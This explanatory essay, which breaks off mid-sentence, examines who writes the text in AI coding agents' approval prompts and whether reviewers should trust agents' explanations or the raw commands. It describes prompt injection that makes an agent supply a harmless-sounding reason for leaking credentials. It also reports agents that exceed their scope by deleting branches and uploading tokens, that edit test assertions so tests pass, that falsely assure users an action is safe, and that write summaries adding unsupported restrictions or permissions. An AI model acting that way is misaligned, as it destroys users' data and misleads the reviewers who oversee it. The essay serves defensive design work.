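# Model-written explanations and raw arguments in AI agents' approval prompts

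## What an approval prompt shows and who writes it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions. The model only produces text, so it acts by writing a tool call, which is a request to run a named function or command with specific inputs, called arguments. The client, an ordinary program around the model, reads the request and carries it out. For example, the arguments for a tool that sends email are the recipients, subject and body, and the argument for a tool that runs shell commands is the command.

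Some calls delete files, publish code or send data to strangers, so many clients ask for permission before running a call. This request is the approval prompt, and whoever answers it is the reviewer, usually the person using the agent. The reviewer's decision depends on the information in the prompt, which may come from several authors, some more reliable than others.

### One call from output to execution

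Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is a convenient example because its documentation covers both the data behind a prompt and the prompt on the screen. Suppose a user asks whether the tests still pass, and the model writes a call to Bash, a tool that runs shell commands. In an example from Anthropic's hooks reference, the input of such a call has four fields: `command`, set to `npm test`; an optional `description`, set to "Run test suite"; a time limit of 120,000 milliseconds; and a setting that keeps the command in the foreground.

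Before a call runs, the client puts it through several checks. It first runs any hooks, which are small programs that a user or an organization installs to block the call, allow it, require a prompt or rewrite its inputs. The client then compares the command with its permission rules in the order deny, ask, allow, and applies the first match. Harmless commands from a built-in list, such as `ls`, skip the prompt. Anthropic points out in its guide to permissions that the client enforces these rules whatever the model writes.

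If no rule decides whether the command may run and the session is in Manual mode, the user sees a box titled "Bash command". The box shows `npm test` under the model's summary of it, "Run the test suite", and also has a notice that the user must approve the command. The user can approve once, approve and stop further prompts for commands that begin with `npm test`, hand later decisions to a classifier model, or refuse. If the user approves, the shell receives `npm test`, and the output goes back to the model. The description doesn't affect what the shell does.

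The description is technically an input of the call, like the other three. For the purpose of approval, though, "raw arguments" means the exact inputs that determine what the tool does, and the description is the agent's explanation.

### The authors of the text

Five kinds of text can appear in a prompt. For `npm test` they might look like this:

| Text | Author | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw arguments | The agent's model | `npm test` |
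| Agent's explanation | The agent's model | "Run the test suite" |
| Tool maker's description | Whoever built the tool | "Executes shell commands" |
| Client's reason for asking | The client, or whoever wrote the rule that triggered the prompt | "This command requires approval" |
| Independent explainer's text | Code or a model other than the proposing agent | "Runs the test script defined in package.json" |

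The last example is invented. The same model writes both the raw arguments and the explanation, but the client executes only the arguments. The command shown in the prompt is therefore the one that will run, even if it is unwise or too dense to read, while the explanation may describe it incorrectly.

The tool maker's description matters most when an agent uses tools from outside companies, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting them. The maker writes the description before any call is made, so it can explain what the tool is for but not what a particular call will do. Makers can also attach hints, which may determine whether a prompt appears. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent Codex always asks for approval before calling an outside tool marked as destructive, even if the tool is also marked as read-only, but this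 safeguard depends on the maker having marked the tool as destructive.

Reasons for asking come from the client's side. OpenAI's documentation of rules explains that a Codex user can write a rule that allows, forbids or prompts for every command with a given beginning, and can add a `justification`, a readable reason that Codex may show in the prompt. A person writes this reason in advance for a whole class of commands. But OpenAI has also instructed the model in Codex to fill in a parameter named `justification` when it wants to run a command outside its sandbox, the restricted environment in which commands normally run. A `justification` can therefore be either a person's policy or the agent's argument for running a particular command. Claude Code usefully identifies the source of some reasons. Anthropic documents that when a hook demands a prompt and supplies a reason, the prompt carries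 a label such as `[settings]` or `[plugin:<name>]` to show where the hook came from. The agent's description has no such label in the prompt that Anthropic pictures.

A client can also show an approval prompt without the command that needs approval. A Codex code change from January 2026, *Chore*, fixed approval requests that included a reason (the command "requires approval by policy") but had no separate field for the command. People using Codex in VS Code or the desktop app had been getting an empty prompt. The change added the command and its working directory to the request.

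Independent explainers are rarer in these products. Claude Code may once have had one. Before version 2.1.257, pressing Ctrl+E on a shell prompt showed a model-generated explanation of the command, according to Anthropic's list of keyboard shortcuts. The explanation would have been independent only if a model other than the one proposing the command wrote it, and Anthropic does not specify in that list which model did.

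Design advice can also leave it unclear who wrote an explanation. *User authorized actions* (2025), part of Amazon Web Services' Cloudscape Design System, recommends that developers include in these dialogs a short description of what the tool or command does, the complete command in a code block when it is too long for the title, and an expandable section for details such as the full arguments. This layout sensibly puts the raw command in front of the reviewer, but the guidance doesn't specify who should write the description. One example pairs the command `npm test` with the assurance that "No files are modified and nothing is published." The command doesn't support that assurance, because `npm test` runs whatever script the project has defined under that name. The description could come from the tool maker, the agent or an independent explainer, and the reviewer would have no way to tell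 which.

### How the agent's explanation comes about

The model generates the call as structured text, filling one field with a command and another with a sentence about the command. The format requires both to be strings but doesn't require them to agree, and no step in the standard sequence compares them. Claude Code's rules for Bash match the text of the command. A hook receives both fields and could look for a mismatch, but somebody would have to write that hook, and judging whether an English sentence fits a shell command is hard to program.

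Hooks can introduce a mismatch between a command and its description. According to Anthropic, a hook that rewrites a call must return all of the call's inputs, including those it doesn't change. If the hook changes the command but copies over the old description, the reviewer reads the model's description of the original command.

Not every tool has a field for an explanation. In Claude Code, the shell tools have one, but the tools that write and edit files take a path and the text to be written, with no description. Any explanation of an edit has to come from what the agent wrote elsewhere in the conversation.

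### A worked example

Suppose a project won't compile and the user asks the agent to try building it from scratch. The model proposes the command `git clean -fdx` with the description "Remove build artifacts".

Git is a program that keeps the history of a project's files. It stores copies only of "tracked" files, which somebody has added to it; all other files in the folder are untracked. A file named `.gitignore` lists the untracked files that git should ignore. These include compiler output, downloaded packages and, very often, a file named `.env`, which holds the passwords and access keys for one developer's machine. Developers list `.env` to avoid publishing it by accident.

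The command `git clean` deletes untracked files, starting from the current folder. Each flag widens or unlocks the deletion:

- `-f` stands for force. With its default settings git refuses to clean without this flag (or one that asks for a preview or an interactive session), so the flag releases a safety catch.
- `-d` extends the deletion to untracked folders and their contents, which git would otherwise leave in place.
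- `-x` removes the protection that `.gitignore` gives. Without it, ignored files survive; with it, git deletes them along with the rest.

The agent has a good reason to include `-x`. Build artifacts are normally ignored files, so a plain `git clean -fd` would leave most of them in place. But git doesn't distinguish build artifacts from other ignored files, so `-x` deletes the ignored `.env` file along with the compiler output. The command also deletes any new source file that the user hasn't yet added to git, because that file is untracked.

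Git cannot bring these files back. It restores a file from a stored copy, and no stored copy of the `.env` file exists if nobody ever added it to git. The command doesn't move files to a trash folder either. The user might be able to recover the files from a backup or get new keys issued.

The description "Remove build artifacts" was true. Any description of four or five words leaves something out, but this one left out the only part that the user would have wanted to think about. Someone who reads it will reasonably expect to lose files that the next build recreates. The raw command contains the warning, in the letter `x`, for a reviewer who knows what the letter means. But even that reviewer can't tell from the command whether this folder has a `.env` file in it. To find out, they have to look at the folder, for instance with `git clean -ndx`, which lists what git would delete without deleting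 anything. Adding `-e .env` to the original command would have spared the file.

A permission rule helps with only part of this. Anthropic's guide to permissions gives the example of a rule that asks about `git clean` commands, which still triggers a prompt when the agent puts the command after another one, as in `cd /tmp && git clean -f`. The rule ensures that a person is asked, but not that they understand the question.

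### Three ways an explanation goes wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the classifier that can replace the human reviewer and lists the reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Three of these reasons also account for bad explanations, and they require different checks.

In the case just described, the agent makes an honest mistake about how far an action reaches and repeats it in its explanation. Anthropic's examples are an agent that treats a shared resource as a test resource and one that treats somebody else's branch (a separate line of work on the code) as its own. A reader can't detect the error from the wording alone, because the explanation accurately reports what the agent wrongly assumes. Comparing the explanation with the command, or with the state of the files, can expose the error.

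An overeager agent goes further than its instructions and presents the extra step as part of the job. Anthropic reports that its internal incident log includes an agent that deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations against a production database. In an example adapted from the log, a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent writes a pattern and issues a command to delete matching branches on the remote server, though the user may have meant only the local ones. An explanation such as "Delete old branches" would describe the command accurately but wrongly imply that the user asked for it, and a reviewer could catch that error only by comparing the action with the original request. Anthropic also warns that an agent could generate justifications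 such as "this is safe because the user implicitly approved it earlier". The reviewer may well remember that there was no such approval, but has to stop and think about it.

Prompt injection can let an attacker influence or write the explanation in an approval prompt. The attacker plants instructions in a file, a web page or a tool's output, and when the agent reads them, they redirect it from the user's task to the attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of a file with an instruction to post the `.env` file to a web address "for validation". That phrase gets the agent to act and supplies a harmless-sounding purpose that the agent may then repeat in the description field. An attacker can also dictate the explanation word for word, so that the reviewer reads the attacker's sentence where the agent's own account normally appears. A reviewer who can read the command can still check the explanation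 against it, because the web address has to appear somewhere in what runs, though possibly inside a script that the command calls.

Anthropic adds a fourth source of danger, a misaligned model pursuing its own goal, though it wrote that it was not seeing this in practice at the time. An explanation from such a model would look to a reviewer like an injected one, since both may be written to get approval.

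### Four views

Designers of approval prompts have four options. They can show the agent's own explanation, because the agent has the whole task in its context and can state what the step is for. They can treat the raw arguments as authoritative, because those are what the client will execute. They can use a rule-based renderer, which is ordinary code that generates a description from the call, so the agent doesn't choose the wording. Or they can have a separately run language model describe the call, because a model can describe commands that no rule anticipated.

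A prompt can combine these, as Claude Code's already does by showing the agent's sentence alongside the command. Whether this is enough depends on whether people can judge raw arguments when they see them, and whether an explanation sways reviewers who can also see the arguments.

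## The case for showing the agent's own explanation

Defenders of showing the agent's explanation point out that many users can't understand the commands that agents want to run. They add that a call's arguments don't contain its purpose, that the agent is best placed to state it, and that a user who reads the purpose can notice when the agent has misunderstood the task.

### Commands that users can't read

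A shell command is a small program in a language that most computer users never learn. Even developers find writing one laborious. *NaSh* (2025), a paper about a shell that takes requests in ordinary language, points out that they have to learn both the shell language and a collection of separate tools, which for unfamiliar commands means reading documentation and experimenting. An agent writes the command for them, but they still have to understand it before they can sensibly approve it.

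Agents also write longer commands than the job seems to need. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for Codex to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex asked for approval of a script that checks whether the file exists, stops with an error if it doesn't, makes the replacement with the editing program `sed`, and searches the file to show the result. A sentence such as "Replace 'hello' with 'replaced' in `../foo`" would have been much easier to judge.

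Even a single argument can be hard for a reader to interpret. In an example from the Cloudscape Design System, a user asks why a checkout service has been throwing errors "this morning", and the agent proposes a command to read the service's logs. The command includes `--start-time 1757000000000`, which is a time in milliseconds since the start of 1970. That is 15:33 UTC on September 4, 2025, or 8:33 a.m. in Seattle. The argument is exact, but hardly anyone could tell by looking at it whether it refers to the right morning. The sample description doesn't mention the time, though an agent could easily have written "since 8:33 this morning".

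### The incident reports

The best evidence that current prompts leave users poorly informed comes from the same paper by Zhong and colleagues. They collected 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing their access to files. They excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Most of the reports (205) were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government catalog of security flaws. The reports cover 13 products, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness without demonstrated harm.

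The researchers first labeled the causes in 100 reports by hand and used them to define the categories. An AI agent then labeled all 290 reports, which helped the researchers check their first 100 labels and gave them a draft for the other 190. They reviewed the agent's output by hand and refined the definitions as they went, but they don't say how often its labels matched theirs. A report can have several causes. The model was a cause in 168 reports, the client program around it in 218, and user review in 105.

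Of those 105 reports, the researchers labeled 80 "auto-approved", meaning the user had let the agent act without asking, and 31 "uninformative approval". Some reports have both labels.

Zhong and colleagues call a prompt uninformative if it shows a command but not its effects on files. Suppose an agent tries to run `cargo build`, which compiles a Rust program, and one of the program's outside packages is malicious. During the build, a script in that package reads the user's SSH key (a credential for logging in to other machines) and changes the user's shell settings. The prompt shows only an ordinary build command. Another of their examples is `python3 setup.py`, which runs whatever code is in the file. A user can understand every word of these commands and still not know which files they will touch.

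The researchers support the claim that complex one-line commands are hard to interpret by citing a report that they summarize elsewhere as a Codex prompt that displayed only the first command before `&&` and hid the rest. Showing the complete raw arguments would fix that without an explanation from the agent. The reports are also complaints that people chose to publish, so 31 out of 290 isn't an estimate of how often prompts fail.

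In some of the reports, users ask for explanations. One complains that Claude Desktop's permission prompts have no "explain" option and says this encourages rubber-stamping. Another requests readable warning labels on destructive commands, and a third objects that the dialog scrolls the agent's reasoning out of view. But Zhong and colleagues didn't compare prompts with and without explanations. In the 80 auto-approved cases, better wording could have helped only by persuading people to leave the prompts on. The researchers do argue that frequent, uninformative prompts drive users to switch them off, but their remedy is a filesystem that holds back an agent's changes until the user has seen which files changed.

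### Effect, purpose and risk

People who ask for an explanation may want to know what the call does, why the agent proposes it, or what could go wrong. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, asked for all three in a forum post titled *Add “Explain” to shell command approval (Run once / Allow / Skip)*. The proposed button would explain what the command does by listing the programs in a chain, the meaning of each flag and the order of the steps. It would also relate the command to the agent's current task and compare success with common failures, such as a wrong directory or a destructive flag. A reply, apparently from Cursor's staff, agreed that the approval card showed only why Cursor had paused, and suggested pasting the command into a separate chat in the meantime.

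Another forum post, *Make Reason Messages Human-Readable in Terminal Command Confirmations*, shows how easily users can confuse these texts. The user who posted it disliked the reason "Not in allowlist: top -c -b -n 1, head -50" and wanted something like "Checking server load as you requested". The reply explained that this message gave the reason for requesting permission, and that the reason for the command, "Check server load with top -c", was already at the top of the card. So the prompt already contained roughly the sentence the user wanted, but the user had mistaken another line for the explanation.

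Amazon's Cloudscape Design System lists the description as an optional part of an approval dialog, but its general guidelines tell developers to show one because some users won't recognize a tool's name. It also tells them to explain whether a change can be reversed and what happens if something goes wrong. The forum posts are evidence of demand and the guidance is evidence of professional opinion, but neither includes a test of whether explanations help people make better decisions.

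The log-reading command shows how far a reviewer can check each part:

| Part | Example | Can the reviewer check it against the arguments? | Who can supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | "Reads error entries from the checkout service log group" | Largely, with some knowledge of the tool: the command names the log group and the filter | The agent, fixed rules or another model |
| Purpose | "To find out why checkout is failing" | No, but the reviewer can compare it with their own request | The agent; others can only infer it |
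| Risk | "Reading logs does not change the function" | Partly: some risks depend on the state of the system | Anyone able to inspect the system |

An action's effect is the easiest part of the agent's explanation to check, but only when the arguments determine that effect. The command `python3 setup.py` doesn't show what the script does, so the reviewer would have to open the file.

Assessing an action's risk often requires investigation. In another Cloudscape example, a user asks the agent to remove staging databases "we stopped using", and the agent finds three candidates. The dialog warns that deletion is permanent and that live services still point to two of the three. A reviewer could learn from documentation that deletion is permanent, but not that services still point to the databases, which casts doubt on the user's belief that nobody uses them. The agent found this by checking, though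 another program with the same access could have done so too.

The strongest reason to include the agent's own explanation of a call's purpose is that the agent chose the call. A second model could read the conversation and make a good guess, but it would still be guessing at another system's reason.

### Catching a misunderstanding

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* gives an example in which the arguments would be baffling on their own. A user asks an agent to reduce customer churn, and the agent contacts the facilities team about office layouts. The agent then explains that customers of sales representatives in a noisy open-plan area leave 40% more often, so it is requesting noise assessments. The user can now decide whether they wanted this kind of help. But they can't check the 40% figure against the message to the facilities team, and the explanation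 would sound just as reasonable if the agent had miscalculated it.

Misunderstandings are frequent in the incident reports. Zhong and colleagues labeled 76 reports as cases where the model pursued the wrong goal and 50 as cases where it went beyond the intended scope. Some agents deleted files when the user had asked to archive or rename them, and one searched the entire home directory for a file that should have been in the project. In another case, a user asked Copilot to move a file and it proposed deleting the whole folder, but the permission prompt prevented the deletion. The researchers' short summary doesn't record whether the user noticed the problem from the command or from an explanation.

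A statement of purpose gives the user something to compare with the request, and software practitioners seem to want to make that comparison. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted and whether they can undo it, as well as whether it is allowed. It recommends that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for.

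The statement has to be specific, though. Some agents in the incident reports changed a test's assertions, which define the expected result, instead of fixing the code. "Make the tests pass" would describe that edit accurately and match what the user asked for. "Change the expected values to match the current output" would also be accurate, but most users would object to it. An agent that doesn't see why the difference matters has little reason to choose the second description.

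A user who notices a problem can often correct it in the approval prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, most Claude Code prompts let the user attach a comment to "No", which the model receives as the reason for the denial before it continues. A comment attached to "Yes" reaches the model only after the action has run.

### The author is the party under review

The main objection is that the approval prompt exists to check the agent, but the agent writes the explanation. The agent's description leaves out whatever the agent overlooked, as when it describes `git clean -fdx` as "Remove build artifacts". *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) raises the same concern about pull requests (proposed code changes that a person reviews), where agents' descriptions of their own changes can be wrong.

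An experiment by Zhong and colleagues suggests that agents often miss effects that their explanations would need to describe. The researchers built 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code checker that deleted source files. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, failed to prevent the damage in 10 of them. The experiment didn't score explanations, but an agent that had missed the danger could hardly have warned a reviewer about it. When the researchers gave the agent a list of changed files after each command, it reversed the damage in eight projects and accepted it in three. In one of the three, a setup script had overwritten the `.env` file, and the agent called the new content "safe and expected for a dependency installation."

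In the remaining project in the original test, Claude Code decompiled the program, converting it back into something closer to readable code, and asked the user before going ahead. In another project, Copilot read the packaging scripts first. When an agent investigates like this, its explanation can include facts that the raw arguments don't contain.

An agent can also give false reassurance. According to one incident report, Claude Code destroyed hours of work by running `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes to tracked files, while assuring the user that its operations were safe. Prompt injection makes this worse. The `python3 setup.py` example comes from a report in which an attacker used a filename to get Copilot to run a script that stole system files. An explanation of that command would have come from an agent already following the attacker's instructions. Anthropic's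 *Trustworthy agents* predicts that misread intentions and prompt injection will both become more serious as businesses give agents more consequential work.

The objection is most serious for purpose, because the reviewer depends on the agent to state it and is least able to verify it. A false purpose can fit the user's request, and the arguments may contain nothing that contradicts it.

Defenders of showing the agent's explanation can answer that most agents under review are making mistakes, not following an attacker's instructions. Zhong and colleagues attributed 130 reports to wrong actions by the model and 21 to prompt injection. This is a reasonable point about priorities, but the counts probably understate attacks, since victims who never notice that their credentials were stolen don't file reports.

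Their more important reply is that the explanation appears beside the arguments, so the reviewer still sees everything a prompt without it would have shown. The explanation may even make the command easier to check. Someone who couldn't work out `git clean -fdx` unaided can look up the claim that `-x` includes ignored files. This is why the flag-by-flag breakdown in the Cursor request is more useful than a one-line summary.

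This reply assumes that reviewers read the arguments as well as the explanation, that they understand enough to spot a contradiction, and that the explanation doesn't make them less careful. The second assumption fits badly with the claim that many users can't read commands. Users who can't read a chained command can't use it to correct a false explanation, so they have to rely on the explanation even when the screen shows both. The reply works best for people who can follow a command only with help, and only if they keep checking the command when the explanation seems to make that unnecessary.

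## The case for treating the raw arguments as the authority

When a reviewer clicks "approve", the client runs the command and ignores the explanation. People who therefore treat the raw arguments as the authority needn't object to explanations. They want the client to show the arguments, treat an approval as covering only those arguments, and make clear which text to trust when the two conflict.

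### The argument

The reasoning has four steps:

1. An approval is a form of consent, and consent should cover the action that will execute.
2. Of all the text in an approval prompt, only the raw arguments determine that action.
3. The explanation can change while the call stays the same, and the call can change while the explanation stays the same.
4. A reviewer who decides from the explanation alone has therefore approved a description, and hasn't reviewed the call.

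The claim about consent is open to dispute, because people often consent based on a description. A patient agrees to have an appendix removed without reviewing each incision. But the patient has already decided to trust the surgeon, who could lose their license. An approval prompt exists to check the agent, so approval can't rest on the agent's own description of what it will do.

It is easy to see that the explanation and the call can vary independently. The agent could describe `git clean -fdx` as "Remove build artifacts", "Free up disk space" or "Delete everything git doesn't track", and git would delete the same files each time. Conversely, "Remove build artifacts" is a fair description of several commands. Suppose a project keeps its compiler output in an ignored folder named `build`. It also has an ignored `.env` file and a new source file that the user hasn't yet added to git, both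 outside that folder. Each of these commands removes the compiler output:

| Command | Deletes `.env`? | Deletes the new source file? |
|---|---|---|
| `rm -rf build` | No | No |
| `git clean -fdX` | Yes | No |
| `git clean -fdx` | Yes | Yes |

The last two differ only in the case of one letter (`-X` deletes only ignored files). Someone who reads only the sentence can't tell which of the three they are approving.

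### Signatures and payments

Engineers encountered this problem with digital signatures long before AI agents existed. Signing software computes a signature from a document's bits and a secret key, so any later change to the bits makes the signature invalid. But the signer sees only how those bits are displayed on a screen. Kain, Smith and Asokan (2002) described how many popular document formats let an adversary build a document whose visible contents change while the signature stays valid, so two people could open the same signed contract and read different terms.

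Under the principle "what you see is what you sign", the content a person reads should be the content they sign. *Robust WYSIWYS* (Josang and Alfayyadh, 2008) points out that a signature's security depends on the computer that produces it as well as on the cryptography. A faulty or compromised computer can make a signer wrongly liable for a document, or wrongly free them from liability. Approval prompts raise a similar problem. If a user reads only "Remove build artifacts" but the product's log records that they approved `git clean -fdx`, the log attributes to them a decision to delete `.env` that they never made.

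Josang and Alfayyadh's proposed method works directly only on documents in traditional ASCII characters (unaccented letters, digits and common punctuation). Documents with richer formatting would need a specially defined layout language. Most shell commands are already plain text, so a client can display them faithfully without much difficulty, though this doesn't make them easier to understand.

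European payment law applies the same principle to payments that need strong customer authentication, such as a transfer confirmed on a phone. Under the dynamic linking rule in Article 5 of *Security measures for the application of strong customer authentication*, the provider must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. It must also tie the authentication code to both, so that changing either invalidates the code, and protect the integrity of what it displays to the payer.

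The rule therefore requires both an accurate display and a link between the approval and the transaction. If a bank displayed the right payee but accepted the code for any transfer, the customer would still be exposed to fraud. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) takes the payment rule as a model for agents. It argues that an approval protects the user only if a compromised agent can't produce it and it commits to exactly the action that executes. In the paper's design, the agent's explanation is not part of what the user approves.

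Claude Code's option to approve all further commands that begin with `npm test` is looser than this. A user who chooses it consents to a pattern, and the client may later run matching commands that the user hasn't seen. This can be informed consent only if the user has thought about everything the pattern allows.

### When the author of the display is the suspect

Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, applies the signing principle to agents' approval prompts and identifies an important difference from older settings, where designers protect the user by moving the display to a component that the attacker can't reach. For example, a hardware wallet, a small device that holds the keys to someone's cryptocurrency, shows the transaction on its own screen so that malware on the computer can't alter what the owner reads.

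The agent normally writes the readable text in an approval prompt, but an attacker may have taken over the agent through prompt injection. Weng therefore proposes that software outside the agent produce the display from the real action, and that the agent's own words appear only when labeled as untrusted.

The arguments are more trustworthy than the explanation, even though the agent writes both, because the client acts only on the arguments. An attacker can make the explanation as reassuring as they like without changing what the client does, but if they make the arguments harmless, the action becomes harmless too. This holds only if the client copies the arguments into the prompt from the call it is about to execute. A command that the agent quotes in a chat message is no more reliable than its explanation, because the client doesn't execute that text.

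Researchers have already reported released products in which a manipulated agent could present a harmful call to the user as harmless, as Weng notes.

Agents are also getting harder to manipulate. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on the testing of its flagship model, says the model resisted 99.79% of injected instructions in outside material, up from 96.23%. At that rate, about one attack in 480 would succeed. The figures come from OpenAI's own automated tests, and a real attacker can keep trying. But if the latest figure is roughly right, most bad explanations will come from agents that nobody attacked.

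### Mistakes without an attacker

Studies of other texts that agents write about their own work give some idea of how often this happens. The most detailed study concerns handoff summaries. A long task can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so clients such as Claude Code and Codex have the model write a summary that replaces most of the earlier history. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) tested whether these summaries contain permissions or restrictions that nothing in the record supports.

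Chu tested small, openly available models on made-up office and coding tasks, such as merging duplicate customer records or publishing a report. Each task had a ledger listing which actions were allowed, which were forbidden, and which needed a named person's approval. A program flagged summaries with suspicious sentences, and two separate runs of Claude Opus 5.5 read the flagged ones. A restriction counted as unsupported if both runs agreed that neither the rules nor the user's request contained it, and that it applied to a read-only tool or to something the ledger allowed without approval.

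On tasks held back from development, the AI readers confirmed unsupported restrictions in 13 of 1,044 summaries by one model (1.2%) and 26 of 1,094 by another (2.4%). False permissions were rarer, at 0.1% and 1.3%. If the readers' judgments are correct, these rates are lower bounds, because the readers saw only the summaries that the program had flagged. But their judgments are uncertain. Chu labeled 60 items by hand and agreed with the AI readers on 78%, which is weak agreement after correcting for chance. Chu also found more errors than they did, so they may have undercounted.

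Many of the false restrictions seem to have begun as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had earlier reasoned that an action might need approval, and the summary listed this as a requirement. The agents' instructions included the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence saying that only actions named in the rules or the user's request need approval, the rate of false restrictions on held-back tasks fell from 1.8% to 0.3%.

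False permissions are more worrying for approval prompts. In one case a colleague approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval, but the summary recorded only that he had approved it with a condition. The agent continuing from this summary renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with filler, the agent didn't rename the folder in any run.

A one-line description of a command should be easier to get right than a handoff summary, because the agent writes it alongside the command and describes one action instead of a whole history. Simple statements of effect therefore probably have a lower error rate than the summaries Chu tested. But a statement about purpose or permission, such as "Rename the folder, as Ben approved", depends on the history just as a summary does. If the client has already replaced that history with a faulty summary, an agent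 that follows the summary faithfully may repeat the error. Commercial agents also use larger models than Chu's main tests did. An exploratory run with a larger model found unsupported restrictions at a similar rate (1.3%) but false permissions in only 0.2% of summaries.

Chu also cites OpenAI's reports of a related fault in models during training. OpenAI flagged 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's because they contained instructions to hide failures or to invent missing data without disclosing it. OpenAI says better grading reduced the problem in later training runs. These figures come from models still in training, so they are a poor guide to what released agents write in approval prompts.

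Evidence from real use mostly concerns what agents claim about their results. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* evaluated 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset and the researchers' own internal traffic, and found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions. This category includes declaring unfinished work done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. An approval prompt appears before the action, when the agent has no result to oversell, so the finding applies mainly to reassurances such as "this is safe". The rate is also measured per session, and a session can contain many prompts. The share of individual statements that severely oversell could therefore be much smaller, although the 1.8% leaves out milder cases.

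A client can't reliably find these errors by searching the agent's reasoning for dishonest plans. *Why do models task game* reports that models often misrepresent their work with no plan to deceive in their written reasoning. Before a misleading report, a model typically writes just that it is time to summarize the work.

Developers' own reports show progress on some kinds of honesty but not all. Anthropic states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 that the model is much less likely than any earlier one to fail to report flawed code. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic describes a "surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of. The first finding is more relevant here, because describing a command is more like reporting flaws in finished code than answering factual questions. But overconfidence is still a problem in short descriptions because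 they leave no room for doubt, so "Remove build artifacts" reads the same whether the agent has listed the files or is guessing.

None of this shows how often command descriptions are wrong. If one in a hundred were wrong, a developer who answered 50 prompts a day would see a wrong one about every two days, and many of those would do no harm. Someone could reasonably accept that risk for routine work. But a wrong description looks like any other, so a reviewer can't spot it without looking at the command.

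### Arguments that people can't read

The obvious objection is that many users can't read a shell command, however exactly it records what will run.

A version of this objection is as old as the principle "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS). *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, by Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues, argues that the principle is strictly false, because a signer never sees the bits of a document, only one of their possible representations. The same is true of a command on a screen, where the client chooses the font, wraps the lines and may cut off the end. An approver therefore always sees a representation of the call, but a designer can insist that the client generate it from the call and leave nothing out.

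Even a complete representation of an action may not help the reviewer understand it. Weng observes that a person can understand a wallet's transaction after a little decoding, whereas an agent's action may be a low-level operation that is much harder to interpret. This is a good reason to give the reviewer help, and Weng proposes a description that code computes from the action. But the agent's explanation should not replace the arguments, because the reviewer would then see only that explanation and have nothing to check it against.

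Payment regulators have dealt with a milder form of the problem, where the details are readable but too long. A company may pay hundreds of people in one batch, which is too many names to read comfortably on a phone. In *Dynamic linking for batch transactions*, a published answer about such payments, the European Banking Authority says the payer must be able to check the list of payees if they wish. The authentication code must still be linked to every payee on the list.

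An agent that sends an email to 200 people could follow the same rule. The prompt would show the number of recipients and a list that the user can open, and the approval would cover exactly those 200 addresses. A user who approves without opening the list hasn't checked the recipients. This is a sensible compromise for long lists, but it doesn't justify hiding a short command.

By this argument, people who can't read shell commands are trusting the agent when they approve an action based on its explanation. That may be reasonable, but an organization shouldn't then count their approvals as independent checks on the agent.

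### Arguments that point somewhere else

A more serious problem is that readable arguments can still be uninformative. For example, `npm test` and `python3 setup.py` run code stored in other files. The second step of the reasoning therefore needs a correction, because although the arguments are the only text in the prompt that affects what happens, the outcome also depends on the files and services the command uses.

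This problem is smaller for the payment rule, because the amount and the payee are most of what a payer needs to know. Approving `python3 setup.py` is more like approving an order to pay whatever is written on a sheet of paper in another room. Even if the bank displayed that order accurately and accepted no other, the customer wouldn't know what they were paying.

The agent's explanation can help here if the agent has read the script, but the user can't tell from the explanation whether the agent read or understood it. It would be better for the client to show the script as part of what the user is approving. As with dynamic linking, the client should also ask again if the script changes before it runs, because the same command would then do something else.

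This works well for a ten-line script that the agent has just written, but badly for a test suite that loads hundreds of files and outside packages, which nobody will read before each run. In such cases, the client may only be able to warn the reviewer that the command's effects are unknown. Weng recommends giving this warning, and a reviewer who sees it can at least run the command in a sandbox or decline to run it.

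This reasoning establishes that a client should show the arguments it will execute and never apply an approval to different ones. It doesn't justify removing the explanation, since the arguments don't contain the agent's purpose. It also doesn't show that displaying the arguments will protect anyone. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (2016), a talk on authorizing bank payments, cites a 2008 study by AlZomai and colleagues in which 21% of attacks that significantly changed an account number got past the user. A reviewer looking at a shell command rarely has a correct version to compare it with, whereas a bank customer usually has the correct account number.

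## The case for a description computed from the call

Reviewers who can't read a command need a translation, but a language model doesn't have to write it. Ordinary code can split the call into its parts, look up what each part does and fill in a sentence that a programmer wrote in advance. Supporters of this rule-based approach agree that the raw arguments are authoritative, and they want the readable text to be generated by code, without consulting the agent.

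Code gives the same description of the same call every time, so developers can test it, and one fix corrects a mistake for every user. An attacker who has taken over the agent can't reword the description. But the attacker still chooses the call, including any names that the code copies into the description, such as an attachment called "approved by IT.pdf", so the code has to make clear which words it copied.

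Explainshell, a website by Idan Kamara, is an older program of this kind. It parses a shell command and uses the manual to explain its parts. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *Explainshell*, the site draws on 29,761 manual pages from Ubuntu. A reader learns what the flags mean, but not whether the command is dangerous. Weng built a prototype that tries to describe the danger.

### Consent integrity

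Weng adapts the signing principle to agents under the name "consent integrity". A system has this property if it meets four conditions for every consequential action:

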